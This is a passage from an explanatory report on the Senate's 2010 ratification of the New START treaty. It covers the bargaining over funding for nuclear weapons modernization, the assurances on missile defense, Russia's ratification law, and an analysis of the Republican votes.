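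With yearly appropriations, builders can do only as much work in a year as that year's money allows. Kyl compared this with the way the Defense Department buys an aircraft carrier. For a $4 billion project that will take about four years, Congress can provide $1 billion a year or set aside the whole amount at the start. With all the money set aside, a builder who does 15 months' work in the first 12 can pay for it and finish early. As in November, Kyl suggested three years' money for the two buildings, but he did not put a number in the amendment.

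Kyl wanted the new buildings at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos finished early. Managers at Oak Ridge had told him that the new facilities would save the roughly $200 million a year it cost to keep the old ones going. At Los Alamos, the government had to put a new roof on a building it planned to abandon in 10 or 12 years, because the old roof was so bad that the weather disrupted work inside. Kyl also argued that work on some of the warheads required the new buildings by 2020, and the November plan allowed full completion to slip past that date.

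Some critics warned that Congress could take back any unspent money. Kyl thought it "highly unlikely" that appropriators who had agreed to fund the buildings would then divert the money to water projects. Others objected that the Energy Department had never paid for anything this way. Kyl replied that the Manhattan Project, which predated the department, had used the same approach.

John Kerry, who was managing the treaty on the floor, thought the amendment could do harm. The engineers were already working as fast as they could, and by the time the department had hired and trained more, the design would be done. Spending billions in a short period might also take money from work on the warheads. He did not want another certification between the Senate's vote and the treaty's entry into force. He also pointed out that the Senate could make a president ask for money up front but could not guarantee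 that he would get it.

Kerry and Kyl settled on new wording that afternoon.

| | Text Kyl called up | Text the Senate adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Design work | "accelerate" | "accelerate to the extent possible" |
| Money | "request advanced funding, including on a multi-year basis" | "request full funding, including on a multi-year basis as appropriate" |

Each change gave the president more discretion. "To the extent possible" let the engineers keep their existing pace if they could go no faster. The resolution does not define "full funding", so a president could take it to mean whatever each year's construction required. "As appropriate" let him decide whether to request several years' money at once.

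Kyl himself told the Senate that "Nothing in this amendment reduces the President's decisionmaking or flexibility", in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Further Modified* (2010). Obama would still decide how and when to request the money. Kyl had won a formal suggestion that the Energy Department try a method it had always avoided. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee had defended the amendment similarly, as a "nudge" to a slow government.

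The timing weakened the promise further. The president was to request full funding only "upon completion of the design and engineering phase", which the administration did not expect before 2013. Obama's first term would end in January of that year, so he was certifying that he would make a request that might fall to another president.

Kyl also wanted a condition requiring the president to update the 1251 report every year, and he told the Senate that the administration had agreed. The resolution contains no such condition. Obama had promised annual updates in a letter two days earlier.

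### The letters of 16 and 20 December

That letter replied to four senators with more influence over the money than Kyl. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, and Thad Cochran, a Republican, led their parties on the Appropriations Committee. Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, and Alexander, a Republican, sat on the subcommittee that handles the Energy Department's weapons budget. The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) prints both sides of the exchange.

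On 16 December the four senators wrote to Obama that they supported both the treaty and full funding for the November plan. They asked him to include the money in his future budgets and to update the plan each year. Because the NNSA is part of the Energy Department, a freeze or other limit on non-defense spending could also restrict the warhead budget. The senators therefore asked him to count the NNSA's modernization money as defense spending, "and, therefore, not subject to such limitations".

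Obama replied on 20 December. He agreed to the annual updates and wrote that his administration would pursue the programs "for as long as I am President". He added that if he limited non-defense spending, the Weapons Activities account would be "considered on the same basis as defense spending".

On the last point, Obama gave the senators a little less than they had asked for. The promise protected the warhead budget from a freeze that exempted the military, but not from one that included it. It also covered only limits in Obama's own budget requests, and Congress could impose others by law. Alexander told the Senate that Obama had agreed to request the money. That is a fair reading of the letter, although Obama wrote that he would "pursue these programs" and named no sum that he would request for any future year.

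The senators also made a promise, calling modernization "a long-term commitment by each of us". It had some value because appropriations bills rarely get far without the leaders of the committee that writes them. But it was a personal pledge from four senators. Nobody from the House signed, and Republicans were about to take control there. Alexander claimed only that the exchange made the plan "more likely to become a reality".

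### What Obama certified

On 2 February 2011, Obama sent the Senate six certifications, which appear in the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011). Two of them concern modernization. In the third, he stated that he intended to modernize or replace the triad and maintain the rocket motor industry. In the fifth, he stated that he intended to speed up the design of CMRR and UPF where possible and to request full funding once the designs were complete. He kept almost exactly to the Senate's wording and added no sums or dates. He signed the instrument of ratification the same day, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported, and the treaty entered into force three days later.

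With that message Obama met conditions 11 and 13, which concerned his intentions at the time. If costs rose and he changed his mind a year later, senators could accuse him of breaking his word, but he would have violated the resolution only if he had never meant what he certified. His successors had made no such certification. Only condition 9 continued to apply, and the resolution sets no penalty for a president who sends the shortfall report late or not at all.

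Corker was so pleased with the additions on modernization and missile defense that he told the Senate he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010" (Congressional Record, 2010). But even an act of Congress could not have obliged later Congresses to fund modernization.

Jeff Sessions of Alabama raised the same difficulty about a missile defense interceptor that the administration had promised for 2020. He told the Senate it would be ready only "if we as a Congress fund it over that decade", and Obama would be gone by then. The two buildings might take even longer. The committee that wrote condition 9 had allowed for the possibility that Congress might not pay, in which case the president would have to explain the consequences to Congress.

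## What assurances were given on missile defense?

The Obama administration assured senators that New START would not limit American missile defenses, and Obama promised to deploy all four phases of a new defense system in Europe. The Senate wrote these assurances into its resolution and required Obama to repeat them to Russia. Russia's parliament answered in January 2011 with a law that reserved the right to leave the treaty over missile defense. Two years later the administration canceled the fourth phase.

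### Why senators were worried

Missile defenses use interceptors, which are missiles that destroy other missiles in flight. In 2010 the United States had 30 of them in Alaska and California to protect its own territory against a small attack. Russia worried about future American defenses. A nuclear power deters attack by being able to fire back with the missiles that survive a first strike. If it has fewer missiles, its enemy needs fewer interceptors to stop the survivors, so a country that agrees to cut its missiles has a reason to ask about the other side's defenses.

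In the treaty's preamble, the two governments recognized an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms and agreed that it would matter more as arsenals shrank. They added that "current" defenses did not undermine either side's offensive forces. The Senate's debate on the preamble appears in the Congressional Record under the unrelated title *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Act of 1999* (2010). In that debate, McCain objected to the word "current" because he thought it implied that future defenses could undermine the treaty.

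Russia had drawn much the same conclusion on 7 April, the day before the signing, in a declaration published in English as the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Russian Federation Concerning Missile Defense* (2010). In its first sentence, Russia declared that the treaty could be "effective and viable" only if the United States did not build up its missile defenses in quality or quantity, but in the second it claimed a right to withdraw only over a build-up large enough to threaten Russian nuclear forces.

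Some Republicans also objected to Article V's ban on putting interceptors in converted missile silos. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas wanted to keep the option in case threats changed while the treaty was in force.

Kyl was more worried about how a future president would behave. He expected that if the United States developed a missile defense that Russia disliked, Russia would threaten to leave the treaty, and the president would have to choose between the two. He suspected that Obama, for one, would be wary of proceeding with the defense. In February, before the treaty text was complete, Kyl, McCain and Lieberman had raised this concern in a letter to the national security adviser, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They warned that "even as a unilateral declaration" a Russian threat to withdraw would put pressure on the United States to limit its defenses. The Congressional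 Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* describes the same concern among analysts as a possible "chilling effect".

### The administration's answer

The administration had a strong legal answer. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the United States of America Concerning Missile Defense* (2010), dated 7 April, replied that American defenses were "not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia" and that the United States would keep improving and deploying them. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, head of the Missile Defense Agency, testified that using old silos or submarine tubes for interceptors would be "a major setback" for his program. He also thought New START left him freer than the original START treaty had. A government fact sheet, *Ballistic Missile Defense and New START Treaty*, gives as one reason that the United States would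 no longer have to launch its practice targets from only five sites.

These answers did not address Kyl's point about pressure, on which both sides could cite history. When the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, it declared that the treaty would be viable only if both countries complied with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 treaty in 2002, and Russia stayed in START. Kerry and Levin both cited this to show that such declarations meant little.

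Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in 1993, but it never entered into force because of disagreements over missile defense, according to the Foreign Relations Committee's report. In 2000 the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, made the treaty conditional on American ratification of separate agreements about defenses. The supporters' example, START, was the better guide to New START. It was already in force when George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia stayed in it despite its earlier warning. Leaving would have meant losing inspections and limits on American weapons, as it would with New START once that treaty was ratified.

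They also pointed out that Russia did not need the preamble to leave the treaty. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explained, the withdrawal clause let each country decide for itself, and deleting a passage from the preamble would not change that.

Gates also told the committee that neither Bush nor Obama had tried to build a defense that could make Russia's arsenal useless, because it would be "enormously destabilizing" and unbelievably expensive. Some Republicans were less pleased with this argument. *Another Shoe Drops on New START* (Dodge and Graham, 2010), a commentary by two Heritage Foundation analysts, criticized this restraint, arguing that any system good enough to stop missiles from other countries was bound to alter the balance with Russia. But Sessions, who agreed with the analysts about the treaty, told the Senate that ten interceptors in Poland could not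 threaten an arsenal of hundreds of Russian missiles.

### The vote on the preamble

In September, Barrasso tried to strike the preamble's language on missile defense and lost 6 to 12 in the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control lobby group. He and McCain tried again on the Senate floor on 18 December and lost 37 to 59. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 282* lists 36 Republicans and Lieberman in favor and three Republicans against. Nine of those 36 Republicans voted for the treaty four days later.

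AFP (2010) reported that the amendment would not have changed U.S. obligations but, like any change to the text, would have forced new talks with Russia and in effect killed the agreement.

Kerry said the passage was there because Russia had wanted binding limits on American defenses and had not got them. In a negotiation, he said, you sometimes let the other side have "a little something that is meaningless to you" because it helps them with their domestic politics. If the Senate removed the passage, Russian leaders would have to find another way to deal with those politics.

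Kyl at first thought that the preamble could not be both meaningless and too important to touch. He later decided that Kerry was partly right, since it meant nothing to the American negotiators and "everything to the Russians", but he saw this as a reason to remove it. The two senators agreed that the passage did not bind the United States and that Russia valued it, but disagreed about whether Russia only wanted something to show at home or was preparing an excuse to leave the treaty.

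### Obama's letter

Shortly before the vote, the White House released a letter from Obama to McConnell and Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader. Much of it concerned the European Phased Adaptive Approach, a missile defense system Obama had announced in September 2009, when he dropped Bush's plan for ten interceptors in Poland.

The first phase, beginning in 2011, would protect southern Europe from short- and medium-range missiles. Later phases would put a land-based version of a Navy interceptor, the SM-3, in Romania and Poland. The fourth phase, planned for the end of the decade, would use an improved SM-3 that could also help stop long-range missiles fired from Iran at the United States.

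Republicans had particular doubts about this last phase. Sessions complained that Bush's interceptors in Poland could have been ready by 2016, while the new missile was not even under development. Dodge and Graham cited a Washington Times report that the administration had already agreed to scrap it. Kyl had heard that officials at a NATO summit in Lisbon that November spoke of deploying the first three phases but only of the fourth "being available".

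In the letter, which the Congressional Record prints in full, Obama wrote, "My Administration plans to deploy all four phases," and promised to take "every action available to me" to support their deployment. But his broader pledge to keep developing and deploying effective defenses applied only while he was president and Congress provided the money. He also wrote that new technology or a change in the threat might alter the "details or timing" of the later phases.

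Corker had asked for the letter and was glad to have it, although he still voted to strike the preamble's language. Kyl had not seen a copy and called it "a last-ditch effort to try to win votes". He wanted to know whether Obama had committed to a backup, a two-stage version of the interceptors in Alaska that the United States could put in Europe if the SM-3 failed. The letter did not mention a backup. McCain was grateful for the letter but pointed out that "letters are letters and Presidents don't last forever."

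### What went into the resolution

Four days later, the Senate adopted an amendment from McCain, Lieberman and Corker that gave much of the letter a firmer legal form. The amendment became condition 14 and the last part of understanding 1.

| Assurance | Legal force | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of 18 December | A president's promise | He will support the deployment of all four phases in Europe |
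| Condition 14 | Binds the president | Before the treaty enters into force, he must certify that US policy is to keep developing and deploying missile defenses, and he must tell Russia so when the two governments exchange their instruments of ratification |
| Understanding 1 | Part of the document handed to Russia | The treaty limits defenses only through Article V, and neither the preamble nor Russia's statement creates a legal obligation |
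| Declaration 1 | The Senate's opinion | Further limits on missile defense are not in the national interest, and senators expect briefings at least twice a year |
| Declaration 2 | The Senate's opinion | The United States is free to build defenses against missiles of all ranges |

Condition 14 covers all phases of the European system and, as a "technological and strategic hedge", the two-stage interceptor that Kyl had asked about. It includes the American view that better missile defenses would not justify Russian withdrawal from the treaty, but also a concession that the United States cannot limit Russia's right to withdraw.

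New START created a commission of American and Russian officials to settle questions about how the treaty worked. Besides stating the American reading of the treaty, Understanding 1 makes any limit on missile defenses agreed in that commission an amendment, which would need the Senate's consent.

Senators who wanted a much larger missile defense got their strongest language in the declarations, which go further than the binding provisions but have no legal force. Condition 14, a binding provision, concerns threats "from nations such as North Korea and Iran", which matches the policy Gates had described. In declaration 2, the Senate looked forward to moving away from mutual assured destruction, in which Russia and the United States can each destroy the other. It also committed the United States to improving its defenses "both quantitatively and qualitatively", the two kinds of build-up Russia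 had warned against.

Two other conditions touched on missile defense. Condition 5 required Obama to certify that the treaty would not oblige the United States to give Russia flight data from interceptor tests. Condition 12 required him to seek talks with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons, and to certify that American policy was to exclude missile defense from those talks.

Mark Kirk of Illinois wanted to turn Obama's whole letter into an understanding, which would have put the promise of all four phases into the document given to Russia. Kerry objected that Kirk had filed his amendment too late, and the presiding officer agreed. The Congressional Record shows that Kerry readily accepted the McCain amendment, though he thought it unnecessary because it described "what the President is doing anyway". The arms control advocates Isaacs and Reif similarly dismissed the understanding about the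 preamble as "stating the obvious".

McCain thought the amendment was helpful but insufficient. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010), he complained that condition 14 would send its message to Russia's government and not to the Duma, and guessed that the treaty's supporters feared a backlash there.

### Russia's answer

Obama's promises on missile defense were more likely to alarm Russia than his promises of money. A plutonium building would cost American taxpayers billions of dollars, but Russia had little ground to object to one because the treaty allowed both countries to modernize. An assurance about missile defense costs almost nothing extra if the president already plans to build the system, but the firmer he makes it to satisfy skeptical senators, the more it may worry the government he has just made an agreement with.

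Konstantin Kosachyov, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, told reporters in January that Russia's ratification bill would not mirror the Senate's resolution but would "balance the situation", according to The Moscow Times' *Duma Tackles New START* (2011). The Duma passed the bill on 25 January by 350 votes to 96, the upper house approved it the next day, and Medvedev signed it on 28 January. *Russia ratifies and interprets the START treaty* (2011), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, described the law as a response to the Senate and missile defense as the two countries' main dispute over strategic weapons.

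Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* reproduces the State Department's translation of a late draft of Russia's ratification law. *Russia ratified New START* (2011), a post on the specialist blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reports that most of the changes in the final law were editorial. The two countries' ratification documents compare as follows.

| Subject | Senate's resolution | Russia's law |
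|---|---|---|
| The preamble | Imposes no legal obligation | Has "indisputable significance" for understanding what the parties intended |
| Withdrawal over missile defense | Continued American improvements would not justify it | Russia may withdraw if any country deploys defenses that could significantly weaken its nuclear forces |
| Nuclear forces | The president must intend to modernize or replace missiles, submarines and bombers | The government must give the forces "priority funding", and Russia is to develop new weapons better able to overcome missile defenses |
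| Industry | The United States should maintain its laboratories and modernize its production plants | The government must preserve and develop research and production capacity |

The Russian law also repeats the preamble's passage on offensive and defensive arms, with one change. In the preamble, the two governments agreed that "current" defenses did not undermine the other side's forces. The law drops "current" and makes carrying out the treaty conditional on neither side's defenses undermining the other's forces, so American defenses would have to keep meeting that condition after 2010.

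The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the Duma had imitated the Senate's concern with modernization, but this does not show that Russia's spending promises were a side payment. Medvedev won the vote easily, and McCain remarked that the Duma was not "renowned for its independence". The legislators may simply have wanted Russia's document to contain whatever the American one did.

Critics in both countries thought the contradictions were dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* called the Duma's provisions "diametrically opposed" to the Senate's and concluded that there was "no meeting of the minds". In Moscow, Chernenko's *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved* (Kommersant newspaper, 2011) reported experts' fears that the legislators had put a "bomb under the treaty".

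Russia never withdrew from New START over missile defense, even after the United States opened missile defense sites in Romania in 2016 and Poland in 2024. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty before the Polish site opened, but it cited American support for Ukraine. The assurances may have done more harm to later negotiations than to the treaty itself. Condition 12 committed Obama to seek an agreement on tactical nuclear weapons while ruling out discussion of missile defense in the same talks. This gave Russia less reason to negotiate, and no such agreement followed, though Russia might well have refused anyway.

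### The fourth phase

Chuck Hagel, Obama's defense secretary, announced on 15 March 2013 that the Pentagon was ending work on the improved SM-3 interceptor for phase four. He said cuts by Congress had delayed it until at least 2022. The Pentagon would spend the money on better technology for destroying warheads and on 14 more interceptors in Alaska, which would bring the total from 30 to 44. Hagel argued that the additional interceptors would protect the country sooner against Iran and also against North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon the month before.

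Republicans in Congress welcomed the interceptors for Alaska, which reversed a cut Obama had made in 2009. Some suspected that he had dropped the fourth phase to please Russia. A year earlier, a microphone had caught him telling Medvedev that he would have more flexibility on missile defense after his election. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that the decision was a concession and said Russia's objections remained.

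The cancellation is hard to reconcile with Obama's letter. He was still president, and ending a phase is more than a change to its "details or timing". He could fairly put part of the blame on Congress, which had cut the program's funding. But he had promised to take every action available to him, and his administration chose to spend the remaining money on something else. He could reply that the new interceptors served the same purpose for Americans, stopping a long-range missile from Iran.

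Obama did not violate condition 14. It required him to certify, before the treaty entered into force, what American policy was, and in February 2011 the policy was still to deploy all four phases. Condition 9 obliged the president to report on the consequences if Congress underfunded the warhead plan, but the resolution required no such report if a president abandoned part of the missile defense plan. Senators could expect only the briefings they had requested in declaration 1.

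## Did the modernization money win the votes?

The money probably helped win a few Republican votes, most clearly those of Bob Corker and Lamar Alexander of Tennessee. But of the Republicans who had demanded modernization, twice as many voted against the treaty as for it. The timing of the vote is more likely to have decided the outcome, because the same supporters would have been too few to approve the treaty in January. The treaty's effect on the funding is somewhat easier to see, especially in the increase Obama offered in November 2010.

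### The roll call

With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. The Congressional Record shows that all 58 Democrats and allied independents voted yes, so the administration needed seven of the 39 Republicans who voted, and it got thirteen.

| Senator | State | Reasons given, or part played |
|---|---|---|
| Lamar Alexander | Tennessee | The spending plan, inspections, and the advice of generals and Republican secretaries of state |
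| Bob Corker | Tennessee | Modernization, inspections and missile defense |
| Thad Cochran | Mississippi | Wrote to Obama in support of both the treaty and full funding |
| Johnny Isakson | Georgia | The resolution had settled modernization and missile defense |
| Olympia Snowe | Maine | Monitoring of Russia, missile defense and modernization |
| George Voinovich | Ohio | Inspections and the wishes of Eastern European allies; about to retire |
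| Susan Collins | Maine | A written assurance about Russia's tactical weapons |
| Richard Lugar | Indiana | Inspections and practical cooperation with Russia |
| Mike Johanns | Nebraska | Cosponsored the missile defense amendment |
| Robert Bennett | Utah | About to leave the Senate |
| Judd Gregg | New Hampshire | About to leave the Senate |
| Scott Brown | Massachusetts | Declared his support before the last week of debate |
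| Lisa Murkowski | Alaska | Declared her support before the last week of debate |

Kyl, who had bargained for the money, voted no. So did McConnell, who had said in August that the administration only had to satisfy Kyl.

Some accounts describe a narrower victory. The article *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* puts the margin at "just four votes", the difference between the treaty's 71 votes and the 67 it would have needed if all 100 senators had voted. The three absentees were the Republicans Kit Bond of Missouri, Sam Brownback of Kansas and Jim Bunning of Kentucky. Kyl announced that Bunning would have voted no, and the other two probably would have as well. With full attendance, the result would probably have been 71 to 29, and five senators switching to no would have defeated the treaty, rather than the seven needed in the actual vote.

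The December 2009 letter allows a rough test of what the money achieved. All 40 Republicans then in the Senate signed it, telling Obama that they could not accept further reductions without a significant modernization program. A year later, 12 of them voted for the treaty, 25 voted against it and three were absent. (Brown, the thirteenth Republican supporter, joined the Senate after the letter.) All 40 had made the same demand and received the same offer, so the offer alone cannot explain why some voted yes.

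### Senators who tied their votes to the money

Corker stated his condition most plainly. In a statement printed in the Knoxville Daily Sun's *Senator Corker outlines support for New START Treaty* (2010), he called the ratification process "an opportunity to push for long overdue investments" and said he had made clear that he could not support the treaty without them. Yet he had voted for the treaty in committee in September, when the administration was still offering the $80 billion plan from May. The committee vote did not bind him on the floor, and he spent the autumn pressing for more. The Moscow Times' *US Senate Support Builds for New START* (2010), published the day before the final vote, described him as only leaning toward approval.

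Alexander mentioned the $85 billion plan in the first sentence of his speech announcing his support. He later told the Senate that it should "under no circumstances" ratify the treaty without modernization. He also described the letter that he, Cochran, Inouye and Feinstein had sent to Obama as a kind of exchange, in which the senators would vote for the treaty and the money, and Obama would request the money. The letter is the closest anyone came to a written bargain over votes. But Inouye and Feinstein, both Democrats, had given no sign that they might vote no. And Cochran had voted for the original START treaty in 1992 and for START II in 1996, so he might well have supported this one with less money for modernization.

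If Alexander, Corker and Cochran had all voted no, the treaty would still have had 68 votes, enough even with every senator present. The money was decisive only if it also swayed several senators who emphasized it less. Isakson, Snowe and Voinovich are the most likely. Isakson thanked Kerry and Lugar for making sure modernization and missile defense were "buttoned down". Snowe went through the November plan in detail and credited its improvement to Kyl and Corker's persistence. Voinovich said Kyl's work had won modernization the attention it deserved.

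That arithmetic wrongly treats the votes as independent. Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* reports that the administration could count on only six Republicans by the last weekend. With the 58 Democrats and independents, that made 64 votes, one short of what the treaty needed with the 97 senators who voted and three short of what it would have needed with all 100. Alexander, Corker, Isakson and Bennett came forward only in the final hours before the Senate voted on 21 December to end debate, though The Moscow Times counts Alexander, and not Murkowski, among the first six. Alexander was the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, and his defiance of McConnell and Kyl probably made it easier for others to join him. The two Tennessee senators, Alexander and Corker, therefore mattered more than two votes out of 71 would suggest.

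Their state also stood to gain, since Oak Ridge was to receive UPF, the uranium plant, at a cost of several billion dollars. But local interest does not explain the pattern of votes. Both Texas senators voted no, although the plan included money for an explosives plant in their state. In Nevada, which has the old nuclear test site, the Republican John Ensign voted no and the Democrat Harry Reid voted yes. The three weapons laboratories are in New Mexico and California, whose senators were all Democrats. Alexander pointed out that none of the facilities was in Kyl's state, Arizona.

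The money was for a national program, so Obama could not send it only to the states of senators who supported the treaty. Once he had promised it, a Republican who wanted a plant built but disliked the treaty could vote against the treaty and still get the plant.

The administration did not get Kyl's vote, but it may have benefited from his delay in lobbying against the treaty. In his closing speech, he said he had not urged "a single colleague" to oppose it until its supporters moved to end debate. By contrast, he said he would ask every colleague to oppose the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Senate had rejected in 1999, if Obama brought it back. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Republican leaders announced their opposition to New START only in the final weekend.

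While Kyl was bargaining, undecided Republicans had not been told to vote no, and some used the time to study the treaty and talk to its supporters. The long negotiation over money may therefore have helped the treaty by delaying an organized campaign against it. But the negotiation also nearly prevented ratification. When Kyl suggested delaying the vote in November, Obama looked unlikely to find the Republican votes he needed, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Poised to Ratify New START* (2010).

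### Advice, inspections and missile defense

Many of the treaty's supporters thought good arguments alone had persuaded the thirteen Republicans. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* concludes that they found the national security case compelling. The Stimson Center emphasizes how much expert advice they had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the laboratory directors and many retired commanders backed the treaty. Richard Allen was the only one of Ronald Reagan's leading national security advisers to oppose it. All six living Republican former secretaries of state supported ratification.

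The advice clearly mattered to Voinovich. He had spent much of his career supporting the countries of Eastern Europe against Moscow, and in November he had told the Senate he was worried about the treaty. Despite its title, Vote Smart's *Military Construction and Veterans Affairs and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2010* is the speech in which he explained his decision to vote yes. He had spent 10 to 12 hours in meetings and briefings and consulted three former secretaries of state. The president of Latvia had called to ask him to ratify the treaty, and Poland's president supported it too. If the countries most afraid of Russia wanted the treaty, he had little reason to oppose it on their behalf.

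But every Republican senator had access to the same generals and former officials, and only a third of those voting followed their advice. So expert advice, like the money, doesn't by itself explain why some Republicans voted for the treaty and others voted against it.

The two are also hard to separate. In an article that Alexander had printed in the Congressional Record, five of the former secretaries gave the administration's modernization plan as one of their reasons for supporting the treaty, and wrote that funding had "become part of the negotiations in the ratification process". The sixth, Condoleezza Rice, wrote separately. According to another speech in the Congressional Record (2010), she attached two caveats: the smaller force made modernization more urgent, and the Senate had to make clear that it was not accepting a link between offensive weapons and missile defense. Voinovich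 quoted the laboratory directors' letter of support, which they wrote after the November increase. A senator who took these people's advice was therefore influenced indirectly by the money.

Inspections had a more direct appeal, because the United States had not been able to carry out any for a year. Corker listed them first among his reasons for supporting the treaty. Alexander expected them to yield "a treasure trove of intelligence". Snowe, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, was impressed that inspectors would count the actual warheads on a missile. The old treaty had assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type.

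The same provisions did not reassure other Republicans. Mark Kirk of Illinois calculated that at 18 inspections a year, the United States would need more than 40 years to inspect the whole Russian arsenal. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2010), called verification "probably the major issue" for him. He credited the administration for its work on modernization but questioned whether anyone could be sure that future Congresses would pay for it. Missile defense and Russia's tactical weapons also troubled him. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who had voted for both START in 1992 and the Moscow Treaty, had similar complaints.

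All three voted no. Most of their objections concerned Russia and the text of the treaty, which spending on American laboratories could not change. This is probably the main reason so many Republicans welcomed the money but still opposed the treaty.

Promises on other subjects, including one that cost nothing in the budget, persuaded some senators whom the money may not have. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that Collins announced her support after Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, promised in writing that the administration would also work to reduce Russia's tactical weapons.

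Obama's missile defense promises appear to have won Johanns's vote. The Council for a Livable World lists him with the Republicans who resisted a quick vote in early December, and he was not among the 67 senators who voted to end debate on 21 December. The next day he cosponsored the amendment that wrote those promises into the resolution, and then voted for the treaty. The total in the spending plan had not changed since November, so missile defense is the better explanation of his late decision. This is uncertain, because the Senate also adopted Kyl's amendment on the two nuclear buildings on 22 December.

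Obama's letters on missile defense and funding, dated 18 and 20 December, came too late to explain all the Republican support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Update* (2010) records that the Senate had already voted 66 to 32 to take up the treaty. At least eight Republicans must have been in that majority, though some may have wanted only a debate.

### The timing of the vote

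Democrats were about to lose five seats, which would leave them and their allies with 53. The Hill's *Bipartisanship in the 112th* lists the ten Republican supporters of the treaty who would still be in the Senate in January. Their votes would have brought the total to 63, four short of the 67 needed with everyone present. Unless absences lowered that threshold, the administration would have had to win over four Republicans who were newly elected or had just voted no.

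No comparable calculation shows that the treaty needed the extra money. Everyone knew which senators were leaving, but any estimate of the money's effect depends on guessing how senators would have voted without it.

Holding the vote after the election may also have changed how some senators voted. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* argues that the timing gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to break with their party. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty, three were leaving the Senate and would not face their party's voters again as senators, and none of the other ten faced another election before 2012. The treaty would still have passed with 68 votes without the three departing senators, so their retirement was no more decisive by itself than the support of Alexander, Corker and Cochran.

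The same article attributes most of the opposition to polarization and electoral politics. The records of long-serving senators offer some support for this. Eight Republicans who voted for START in 1992 were still in office in 2010. Of these, only Cochran and Lugar voted for New START, while Grassley, Hatch, McCain, McConnell and Shelby voted against it and Bond was absent. A Republican president had negotiated the earlier treaty. But the treaties and the times also differed. Grassley, for example, complained that New START required more of the United States than of Russia and had weaker verification than its predecessor.

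Holding the vote before Christmas also risked losing Republican support. Kyl complained that Democrats were forcing through too much business before the holiday, and Rice thought the next Congress should debate the treaty. A Republican who might have voted yes after a longer debate could use the hurry as a reason, or an excuse, to vote no. The administration accepted this risk because it expected fewer votes for the treaty in January.

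### Would the money have come anyway?

Calling the modernization money the price of ratification implies both that it changed votes and that the treaty changed the amount of funding. Either could be true without the other. Kyl used the treaty to get a larger budget and then voted no. Conversely, Obama might have planned to spend every dollar even without the treaty, and Snowe might still have found the plan reassuring enough to vote yes.

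Several facts suggest that much of the money would have come without a treaty. Obama asked for a 10 percent increase in February 2010, two months before he signed New START. Tom D'Agostino, who ran the NNSA under both Bush and Obama, testified in July that his agency's plans were "essential irrespective of whether or not New START is ratified". In the debate, Levin quoted this to support the treaty, and Kyl and John Thune quoted a version of it to support Kyl's amendment. Spencer Abraham, an energy secretary under Bush, wanted to keep the funding and the treaty separate. He wrote that the increase was "correct and long overdue" but was no reason for any senator to endorse the treaty.

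Corker disagreed. He told the Senate there was "no question" in his mind that the commitments would not exist without the treaty.

Each of these men had a reason to say what he did. D'Agostino wanted the money for his agency, and it suited the administration to show that its promises were sincere. Kyl owed nobody a vote for the money if the laboratories deserved it in any case. Corker had to explain to Tennessee voters why he had sided with Obama, and a large gain for the laboratories was a good explanation.

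In June 2010 Gates told senators that he had spent four springs asking Congress for modernization money, and that for the first time he had "a fair shot of actually getting money for our nuclear arsenal". Two of those springs were under Bush, when there was no treaty before the Senate. The need for new buildings predated 2010, but Democrats now had a reason to support them.

The November increase looks even more like a product of the treaty. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the nuclear weapons spending bill, so he would normally have expected to hear about such a change early. But he says in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senate Floor Speeches by Sen. Byron Dorgan* (2010) that he learned of the additional $4 billion from the radio.

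Even so, not all of the November money was a concession. Part of it covered higher construction costs and contractors' pensions, which the administration would have had to deal with sooner or later. To help the treaty, the administration released its 2012 figures early and probably chose a larger sum than it would have in an ordinary year.

Both sides had an interest in making the concession look large. The five former secretaries of state credited Kyl with much of an increase from $70 billion to $84 billion. Kerry told the Senate that Obama had raised the ten-year budget from $70 billion to more than $85 billion. But the plan sent to Congress in May had already reached $80 billion, and Kyl did not publicly estimate the shortfall until August. Only the $5 billion or $6 billion added in November clearly followed his demand. Kyl may also have influenced the May plan, since he had helped write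 the law that required it.

Without a treaty, Obama would probably still have sought a larger weapons budget than Bush had, but a somewhat smaller one than he promised in November. Congress's response is harder to guess. A Republican House might have sympathized with the laboratories, but it also wanted to cut spending, and fewer Democrats would have had a reason to defend the increase.

### Extortion, prudence or consensus?

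Supporters of disarmament often thought that Republicans were holding the treaty hostage. Kristensen, in *New START Ratification*, accused "a handful of Senators" of misusing questions about verification and other matters to "extort billions of dollars" for favored projects. The charge is partly right. Obama needed Republican votes and was running out of time, and Kyl, who did most to raise the offer, then voted no. But Kyl had wanted money for the laboratories before Obama took office, and he had no plant in Arizona to protect. Obama also saw value in the spending, since he had already asked for most of it. "Extort" therefore fits the November increase much better than the whole $85 billion.

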